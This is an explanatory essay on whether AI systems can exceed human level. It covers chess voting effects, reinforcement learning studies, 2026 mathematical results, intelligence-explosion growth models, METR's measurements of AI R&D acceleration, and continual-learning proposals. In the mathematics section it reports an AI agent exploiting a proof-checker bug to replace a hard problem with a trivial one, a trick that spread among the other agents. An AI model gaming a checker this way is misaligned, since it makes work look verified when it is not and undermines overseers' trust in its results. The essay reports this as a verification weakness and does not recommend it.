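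The effect is like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the right move 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

In chess the gain can be even larger, because players' mistakes can be spread over many different moves. If 30 per cent of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among seven bad ones, each bad move gets only 10 per cent. A model trained on these players would play the best move 30 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time at a temperature near 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their simplifying assumptions, a model that reproduces the players' mixture of moves can't beat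 the best player, while one that picks the most popular move sometimes can.

Lowering the chess model's sampling temperature raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This suggests that the model usually plays much like the players whose games it was trained on, and gains most by avoiding blunders at a few critical moments.

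Voting can't correct an error that most players share. If most weak players fall into the same trap, the low-temperature model will fall into it every time, while a single player might escape by luck. Voting therefore helps less as players get stronger and more alike. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves than in the weaker groups'. That fits their explanation, but none of the models got far above 1500, so the limit could also come from the network, which is small and has to play without seeing the board.

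Pretraining can therefore take a system past the people whose work it learned from if they collectively know enough and make different mistakes. This doesn't help when they all lack the same concept. A vote among all the natural philosophers of 1600 would have corrected many arithmetic errors but would not have produced a theory of gravity. Zhang and colleagues note that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

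### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers no longer train their systems only to match human output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model's answer to a math problem is correct or its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns from the result. A correct solution gets full credit even if no person would have written it. Genewein and colleagues support Sutskever's impression that the later stages of training, which often include such tasks, now rival pretraining in the amount of computing they use.

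People who argue that training on human data limits AI to human level now have to claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among abilities that human data already gave it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They were responding to a common belief that models discover new ways of reasoning through this training, as game-playing programs discover new strategies. The success of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had encouraged that belief.

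The researchers compared pretrained models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with probability p of solving a problem at each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once. If it succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts, it has about a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, even though its average score on single attempts would suggest that it can't solve the problem.

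The models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook the trained versions when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

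Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 90 per cent on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. The average score on a single attempt rises from 1 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each one, while the trained model will almost certainly solve the first and never solve the second.

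Lucky guesses could have favoured the original models, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by chance. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had answered 25 of the hardest correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was properly reasoned. After reinforcement learning, the model had a properly reasoned attempt for 23 out of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess will almost never pass every test. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

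Distillation, in which a weaker model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A small model trained on R1's solutions solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts. This shows that a small model can acquire new ways of reasoning, but not where R1 got them, since R1 had been through both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

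The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning, as practised on fairly small models in early 2025, mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more of it would take a model beyond the abilities it started with, and they suggest trying longer training and repeated interaction with an environment. Their models also answered self-contained questions, whereas more recent systems can spend days on a project.

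The distinction between adding an ability and sharpening one also gets weaker as tasks get longer. If a task has five steps and the original model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 80 per cent a step, the model will complete the task about a third of the time. The original model could already produce the solution, but too rarely for anyone to find it in practice. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the answer given an astronomical number of attempts, so they count only what a model can do in a realistic number. By that standard, making each step more reliable gives the model a new ability on long tasks.

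Reinforcement learning can also help when developers run short of human text, a problem separate from any limit on the concepts that text contains. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the shortage could come within the decade. A model trained carelessly on its own output tends to stop improving or get worse. But if it uses extra computation to find better answers, and developers keep the good ones, the next model can learn to produce them directly. AlphaZero improved at board games in a similar way. The method needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is easiest to find in mathematics.

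### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems have recently produced many mathematical results that their developers present as new. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Their list also includes faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are for any computer.

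These results have had different amounts of checking. A new way to multiply matrices is easy to verify, because anyone can work through the algebra and count the multiplications. The proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Genewein and colleagues describe the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis only as candidates.

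Many of OpenAI's manuscripts are in Lean too, according to Genewein and colleagues. A mathematician has to check any others line by line, so the hundreds of manuscripts can't all be counted as theorems yet.

Lean checks that a proof's conclusion follows from the definitions, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper's title claims. The checking software can also have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents.

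Scores on mathematical tests are weaker evidence about discovery. Genewein and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematical problems, as one of the tests on which models are quickly approaching the maximum score. The problem writers already knew the answers, so a high score shows mastery of known mathematics, which even people who think these systems can't pass human level expect.

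A correct proof of an open conjecture is different, because no person had found one. If even a modest share of the new results hold up, systems that began with human data have gone beyond what people had achieved, at least in mathematics. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of such a system's skill came from human papers and how much from its own trial and error, but this may not matter much for the practical question of whether developers can start from human data and pass human level.

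The results bear less directly on the claim about concepts, because someone who proves an existing conjecture answers a question that people asked, in terms that people defined. But mathematicians sometimes invent concepts while answering such questions. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group while working out which equations have solutions of a certain kind. Mathematicians later used groups throughout the subject, but they took decades to see how useful the idea was. One of OpenAI's manuscripts could contain a comparable concept, and it might be years before anyone noticed.

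Mathematics also depends less than any other field on contact with the physical world, so success there doesn't show that a system could find new concepts in biology or physics. But much valuable work requires no new concepts. On many problems, the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence would spend most of their ten years applying ideas they already had. A system limited to human concepts might pass that test on designing an aircraft but fail it on explaining dark matter.

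## From human-level researchers to superhuman AI

An AI system that could do the work of AI researchers could help build its own successor. In Chalmers's argument, people extend the method that produced human-level AI. If the AI extended the method itself, progress might be much faster. This possibility is the main reason many people expect human-level AI to lead quickly to something better.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

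Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine was "most likely to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". He expected it to learn from experience by reinforcement, so that teaching it would resemble teaching a child, and wrote that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". He would not guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

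Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one, then "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence". The factor of two was a guess, and a lot depends on it, because Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is already better than every human designer. His definition doesn't cover how people would get from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one.

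The modern argument fills this gap with numbers of researchers. Bowden's usual method takes more than twenty years to produce a second trained researcher. Copying a program is much quicker, and the copy starts with everything the original has learned. The argument runs:

1. Developers will build AI systems that can do AI research about as well as human researchers.
2. Developers will be able to run many copies of these systems, and run them faster than people work.
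3. The extra research will improve AI faster than further improvements get harder to find.
4. So AI will improve at an accelerating rate and will soon far surpass people.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, also describes a less direct route to superhuman AI, in which companies make money from human-like agents and spend it on building better ones.

A developer who plans to reach superhuman AI through human-level AI doesn't need all of this. The plan works if progress continues past human level, even at a steady or falling rate. The third premise determines how long the plan would take.

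### Growth when AI does the research

Economists who study research often use a simple model of growth, which looks like this when applied to AI:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of AI capability, A. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can produce halves each time A doubles.

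With human researchers, growth slows unless employers keep hiring. Suppose instead that AI supplies the labour, and that L rises in proportion to A because doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Replacing L with A in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

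The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.81 times | 4.7 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 1.23 times | 30 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 5.3 years. Nothing physical can grow without limit, so the model must break down before then, but it could first describe several years of very fast growth. In the bottom row, growth does not explode, but A still reaches a thousand times its original value within a working lifetime.

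So the argument for an explosion needs β to be less than λ. Computer chips provide some evidence about their ratio. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which makes 22 doublings in 44 years. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings, so if growth was steady throughout, β was about 4.2/22, or 0.19, times λ.

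That is well within the range for explosive growth. Chip progress never became explosive because doubling the transistors on a chip didn't double the number of people designing chips. If software running on the chips replaced those people, better chips would also increase the labor available to design chips. But the ratio for AI algorithms could be very different from the ratio for transistors. It is also harder to estimate, because modern AI has a short history in which companies added researchers and computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

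Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5, spending grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms improve by a factor of 3, for a combined factor of 11.25. At tenfold growth, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. They acknowledge that growth in spending should not count if the cost is meant to stay the same. Without it, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, and reaching 18 times as many researchers takes just under two years.

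Comparing two years with the four decades over which the chip industry added its researchers is too favourable to AI, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances, however long the advance takes. The industry needed an 18-fold increase in researchers to achieve 22 doublings. If AI researchers produced those doublings ten times as fast, the difficulty would also rise ten times as fast, and the workforce would have to grow faster to match. The growth model accounts for this, since β applies to A and not to the date.

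Also, if A measures effective compute, the number of AI researchers a company can run should rise with it, but their ability may rise much more slowly. Chess programs' ratings rose at a roughly steady rate for half a century, while the computers that ran them got exponentially faster. If returns in AI research are similar, explosive growth in computing would produce only ordinary growth in ability.

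The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) raises this objection, among several others, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find and that one bottleneck can hold back an otherwise fast process. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth (the top row of the table) a strong assumption. They expect growth in any finite system to level off eventually, but think nobody knows where this would happen in AI research. Thorstad's objections are strongest against an explosion that runs through dozens of doublings. They give much less reason to think AI would stop near human level, since a few doublings might take it past that point.

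### Computing as a second input

The model has only one input, labour, but AI researchers also need computers. They test most ideas by training models, and a large training run takes a lot of time and money. Suppose a project takes a week of thought and a week of experiments, and the two can't overlap. AI that thought infinitely fast would save the week of thought, which would only double the pace.

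AI researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips. A company that moved half of its experiment chips to running AI researchers would have many more ideas but half as much capacity to test them.

Better researchers might need fewer experiments, though. According to Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a superintelligent researcher might be only three times as productive as a person if progress comes mostly from a long series of small successes that each take routine work. If human researchers regularly miss breakthroughs they could have found in existing data, a superintelligent one might be a thousand times as productive. The essay doesn't estimate the probability of either case, and recommends preparing for both.

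Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computing. With a basic model, they found that the two are substitutes, so extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. With a second model, which accounts for frontier experiments getting more expensive as the best AI models grow, they found that researchers and computing are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks possible on the first estimate and unlikely on the second, and the data don't show which model is right.

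Manufacturing also limits the pace. AI might design a better chip in a day, but a factory still has to make it. Genewein and colleagues expect such steps to dampen the loop but not necessarily stop it. People can also be a bottleneck. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become one at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that haven't been sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

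### Organisations of human-level copies

AI might also become superintelligent without any single system getting smarter. A large company can do things that no employee could do alone, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large organisation of human-level AI systems could outperform any organisation of people in the same way.

Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence requires at least 100,000 years of expert labour on one problem, compressed into about a year. Ten thousand copies of an expert-level AI, each working ten times as fast as a person, would supply that much labour in a year. But Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI by the median person, and a hundred thousand median people couldn't design a jet engine unless some of them first learned engineering.

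Copying makes that much easier. Once one copy had learned engineering, the company could duplicate it, memories included, and would never have to wait for the one employee who understood a particular machine. Identical AI systems could also share what they learn by averaging the changes that learning makes to their networks, instead of relying on slow channels such as speech and writing, as people do. Management might be simpler too, because an AI executive could talk to every employee. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, so human organisations need layers of managers.

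The gain from adding AI researchers depends largely on how well the work can be divided. Second Thoughts imagines a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein working on a single project. They would surely achieve more than one Einstein, but many would be doing routine work or waiting for experimental results. In the growth model, this corresponds to a λ below 1. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress only tenfold. Running the same researchers a hundred times as fast would avoid having to divide the work further, although they would still have to wait for their experiments.

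Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes. Voting helped the chess models because the players they learned from made different mistakes. A hundred copies that think alike would all vote for the same move, so the vote would be no better than one copy's choice. Human organisations benefit from employees with different training and opinions. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much a group of copies can benefit in the same way if they differ only in their instructions and recent experience.

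Errors shared by every copy of an AI may matter less in AI research than they seem to. Much of the work is writing code, running variations on an experiment and checking results. Many copies can do this side by side, and a test can catch an error that all of them share. The danger is greater in deciding what to study, where a thousand copies might all favour the same bad idea.

### The evidence of 2026

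Some of the evidence comes from tests of ability such as CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce a paper, but this is much easier than deciding what is worth researching. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks of ability, which make up most of the existing data, may not reflect how much real research AI automates.

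In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's own research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale it uses, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 3, which Anthropic calls collaborating, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work, AI completes most of a task from a high-level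 request while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the most-used internal platform.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits two weaknesses: the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI rate work that AI produced.

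The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If that share were counted in hours, and Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly while people did everything else as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller because people have to check its work.

Counting code has similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa examined what this implies about the researchers' total output. If they used to spend half their time coding, and each unit of research needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, then even instant coding could at most double both the research and the code. An eightfold increase in code doesn't fit this model. Perhaps AI sped up the other work too, or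 researchers now write code that once wouldn't have seemed worth the effort. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

People who use AI tend to report large gains, but experiments give good reason not to take their reports literally. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, open-source software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time for developers from the first study and 4 per cent less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the later tools probably sped developers up, but it can't tell by how much, because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that benefited most.

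In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The experiment found that AI slowed developers down during the same period as the first estimate. The survey and the experiment measured different things in different people, but the contrast suggests that self-reports are too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

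The most important measurement came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's report. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. The main numerical evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

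METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That could be compatible with progress only doubling. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. The staff may also have exaggerated, as METR's earlier results suggest.

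The report warrants caution for several reasons. Much of the acceleration appears only when the analysis includes models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic could remove anything it considered sensitive, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. METR also studied only one company.

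The report is good evidence for the second premise, because AI labour is already adding a lot to human labour. It is weaker evidence for the third, because adding a large AI workforce would speed up progress at first even if β were greater than λ, just as hiring thousands of people would. The test is whether progress keeps accelerating after AI does most of the research. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that, if the trend in the automation figures continues, Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The test would then come soon, but the extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those AI has already taken over.

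### Research skill without general human ability

The first premise requires a system that can do AI research. Good defined his machine as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, but he used only one of those activities, designing machines, in his argument. A machine that excelled at that would have started the same explosion even if it were bad at other things, such as history.

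AI doesn't even need to be skilled at all of AI research to speed it up. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it. That seems to have happened by November, mostly through AI assisting people. Good had expected something similar, with people and machines doing the best intellectual work in close partnership until an ultraintelligent machine arrived.

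Narrower systems can contribute too. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and with improvements to the circuits of production chips. Such improvements directly help AI development, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve doesn't need an average person's other abilities to make them.

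AlphaEvolve needs an automatic way to score each proposal. Nobody has a similar score for whether a research question is worth asking, and it may take years to find out. Genewein and colleagues think recursive self-improvement might stall or go wrong if developers can't find ways of evaluating AI that keep up with its progress. A system that relied only on automatic scores might get better at benchmarks while its general ability hardly changed.

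Choosing what to study is the research skill most likely to need broad ability. AI researchers have taken ideas from psychology, neuroscience and physics, and they often choose a problem because they understand what people would do with the solution. A specialist AI with knowledge only of machine learning might miss such ideas. But models trained on human text already have knowledge of many fields, so this is mainly a reason to start with human data, and gives little reason to match people at every task first.

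Small differences in judgement can also have large effects on long projects. Second Thoughts gives the example of a programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. With several layers of planning, the gap multiplies again. AI that planned slightly worse than a good researcher might therefore be nearly useless without supervision, while AI that planned slightly better might run whole projects more cheaply than people could. The level of good human researchers would then be an important threshold in practice, even if AI helps a great deal before reaching it.

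The argument does not specify what AI researchers would build. They might improve the language models they came from or find a purpose-built architecture to replace those models. People who favour such an architecture would have to decide whether they could find it sooner themselves or with the help of AI researchers initially trained on human data.

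## Agents that learn as well as people do

AI researchers trained on human data would start with a great deal of knowledge. Proponents of another version of the human-level strategy want to build a system that knows much less but learns as well as a person, then put it to work and let it learn what it needs on the job. It would become superhuman later, through advantages that programs have over people, above all that they are easy to copy.

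### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) made an early and famous case for this approach. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. At that rate they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, assuming they worked every day.

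Turing wanted a faster method. He argued that an adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer could write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped this would make it easy to program. He expected teaching the program to take about as much work as teaching a human child.

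Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with changes to the machine as the mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could often think of a change to fix it.

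Turing also saw a problem with teaching by reward and punishment alone, because each reward or punishment carries very little information. Picking one word out of 1,000 takes ten yes-or-no answers, since 2^10 is 1,024, so a pupil would need 2,500 answers to discover a poem of 250 words. Turing concluded that the teacher needs another way to communicate, such as language. Modern reinforcement learning has the same weakness on long tasks.

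### Sutskever's 15-year-old

Sutskever described a modern child machine in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He thinks the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" have given people the wrong idea of what to build. "AGI" caught on as a reaction to narrow programs, such as those that could only play chess. Pre-training then made models better at nearly everything at once, and people came to picture a finished system that could already do every job.

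That target goes beyond what people can do. Sutskever says "a human being is not an AGI" because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning to get it. He is right if AGI means a system that can do every job, but an ordinary person would come close to qualifying under Google DeepMind's definition, which uses the median human as its standard. Sutskever instead proposes something like a very able 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to go and become a programmer or a doctor. The system would start each job with a period of learning by trial and error.

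Sutskever argues that current models fall short of this because they generalise much worse than people do. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career.

People might learn quickly only because evolution has prepared them to. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours, but could probably recognise cars well enough for driving at the age of five. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, which engineers could find.

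Evolution could still have produced that better way of learning over hundreds of millions of years, and it might be very hard to rediscover. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make them harder to match. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge them. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. The Decoder reports that he later clarified that current methods will keep bringing improvements, but "something important" will still be missing.

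### A thousand copies in a thousand jobs

A system that learned only as well as a person might still become superhuman. In the interview, Patel suggested that it could do so by getting better at AI research, but he also described a way that doesn't need recursive self-improvement. A company could place copies of the learner in jobs throughout the economy, let each copy learn its job, and then combine what they had learned in one model. People can't merge their minds this way. The combined model could do every job, and Patel thinks it would in effect be superintelligent.

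Suppose a company puts 1,000 copies of an agent to work for a year, each in a different occupation, and each copy learns as fast as a capable new employee. If the company can combine what they learn without loss, it ends the year with one system that has a year's experience in all 1,000 occupations. A person would need 1,000 years to get that experience and would forget most of it along the way.

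The system would have superhuman breadth but little depth. If an occupation takes ten years to master, the system would be a promising junior in all 1,000 occupations and worse than the experts in each. The company could instead put ten copies into each of 100 occupations and get up to ten years' experience in each, though the copies would often learn the same lessons twice. If it kept the original arrangement and waited, the system would have ten years' experience in all 1,000 occupations after ten years of pooling.

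Even the junior version would have an unusual advantage on work that crosses occupations, because for most of the 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 occupations, probably nobody has a year's experience of both. But DeepMind's test for superintelligence requires at least 100,000 years of expert labour on one problem, and 1,000 copies working at human speed would supply only 1,000 years in a year. Pooling alone lets a system surpass any individual well before it surpasses large organisations of experts.

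Sutskever doubted that one company's model would end up doing everything. He expected that once one company had put in the large amount of computing and experience needed to become really good at something, rivals would prefer a different niche. Patel replied that the first company with such a learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition was still against it. His intuition about markets may well be right, but it isn't evidence that pooling would fail technically.

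The example also suggests that human-level learning may not be a sharp threshold. An agent that learns ten times more slowly than a person could learn as much by having ten copies work in each occupation, if their experience added up. It would be at a real disadvantage only where other copies have no relevant experience, as when it has to learn one customer's habits or interpret a single strange laboratory result.

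### Why pooling is hard

The simplest way for copies to share what they learn is to write notes for one another, which works even if the models' weights never change. A copy working as a nurse could record which form a hospital uses for a transfer, and every other copy could look it up. The nursing copy would have more trouble writing down how to notice that a patient is getting worse. Also, no copy can read the notes from 1,000 occupations at once.

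A company could also collect records of all the copies' work and train one model on them. Javed told Sequoia Capital that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does something like this with its autocomplete model, gathering data from many users and making one update from the whole batch. The large batch protects what the model has already learned, but Javed considers the method inefficient for teaching a model anything specific. He said a user with particular needs doesn't want to compete with 100,000 other people over what the model should learn.

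The company could also combine the copies' weights directly. If it averages the changes and only one copy in 1,000 has raised a certain weight by 1, the weight rises by just 0.001 in the combined model, and the lesson is nearly lost. If it adds the changes instead, that lesson survives, but a weight that every copy has raised by 1 goes up by 1,000. Both methods cancel the changes if the accountant's copy has raised a weight and the nurse's copy has lowered it by the same amount. With ordinary gradient training, averaging after every small step would avoid much of this, since it amounts to training one model on all the jobs together. But the copies would then have to exchange updates constantly, so none could learn a job on its own.

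A model that learns jobs one after another runs into catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new job makes it worse at earlier ones. This happens even in a network with just three weights, which multiplies each of its three inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Job A has the inputs (1, 1, 0) and the correct answer 2. Job B has the inputs (1, 0, 1) and the correct answer 0. After learning job A, the network has the weights (1, 1, 0), which give 2 for job A but 1 for job B. Ordinary training on job B then lowers the first and third weights equally, to 0.5 and −0.5. The answer for job B is now correct, but the answer for job A has dropped to 1.5.

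The network could do both jobs, since the weights (1, 1, −1) give both correct answers. Training on both jobs together would have found weights that work for both. Training on job B alone damaged performance on job A because the two jobs share the first weight, and nothing in the method protected that weight.

### Sutton's Alberta Plan

Sutton would start below the level of a 15-year-old, with the kind of learning that animals do. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, describe a programme for building agents that live a long time in a world far more complex than themselves. The agent gets only ordinary experience, meaning its observations, its actions and a reward. It learns and plans on every time step of its life, with no separate training period. Sutton and his co-authors give human assistance a low priority because it typically doesn't scale with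 computing power.

Their basic agent has four parts. Perception summarises the agent's past, policies choose its actions, value functions estimate future reward, and a transition model predicts the results of actions so that the agent can plan. The plan's twelve steps build these abilities separately before combining them.

| Steps | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Representation: learning continually from given features, then finding new ones |
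| 3 and 5 | Prediction |
| 4 and 6 | Control, or choosing actions |
| 7 and 9 | Planning |
| 8, 10 and 11 | Prototype AI systems that combine the parts; the last has the name Oak |
| 12 | Intelligence amplification, in which an agent enhances the abilities of another |

The plan takes each problem first in the simplest setting where it appears. Step 1 uses a learner much like the three-weight network, and considers learning rules of this form:

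$$w^{i}_{t+1} = w^{i}_{t} + \alpha^{i}_{t}\,(y^{*}_{t} - y_{t})\,\tilde{x}^{i}_{t}$$

Here w is the weight on input i at time t, and x is the value of that input after rescaling. The term in brackets is the error, the correct answer y* minus the learner's answer y. Each weight has its own step size, α (alpha), which determines how far the weight moves. The algorithm has to learn the step sizes too, so that no expert needs to set them.

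In the three-weight network, a separate step size for each weight could have prevented the forgetting. If the first weight had a step size near zero, training on job B would have changed almost only the third weight and ended close to (1, 1, −1), which does both jobs. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that most weights should have tiny step sizes, so that a new example changes the network only in the right places. His second remedy is continual backprop, a version of the standard training method. Standard training starts with random weights, and Sutton thinks their variety eventually runs out. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training then tests which of them are useful.

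In a network of three weights, anyone can see which one the two jobs share, but in a network of billions the algorithm has to discover this from experience, and the popular methods may not be able to. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning. It cites a 2024 result by Degris and colleagues on RMSProp and Adam, two common training methods that already scale each weight's steps separately. Both were unsuitable for adapting step sizes even in a simple continual learning problem.

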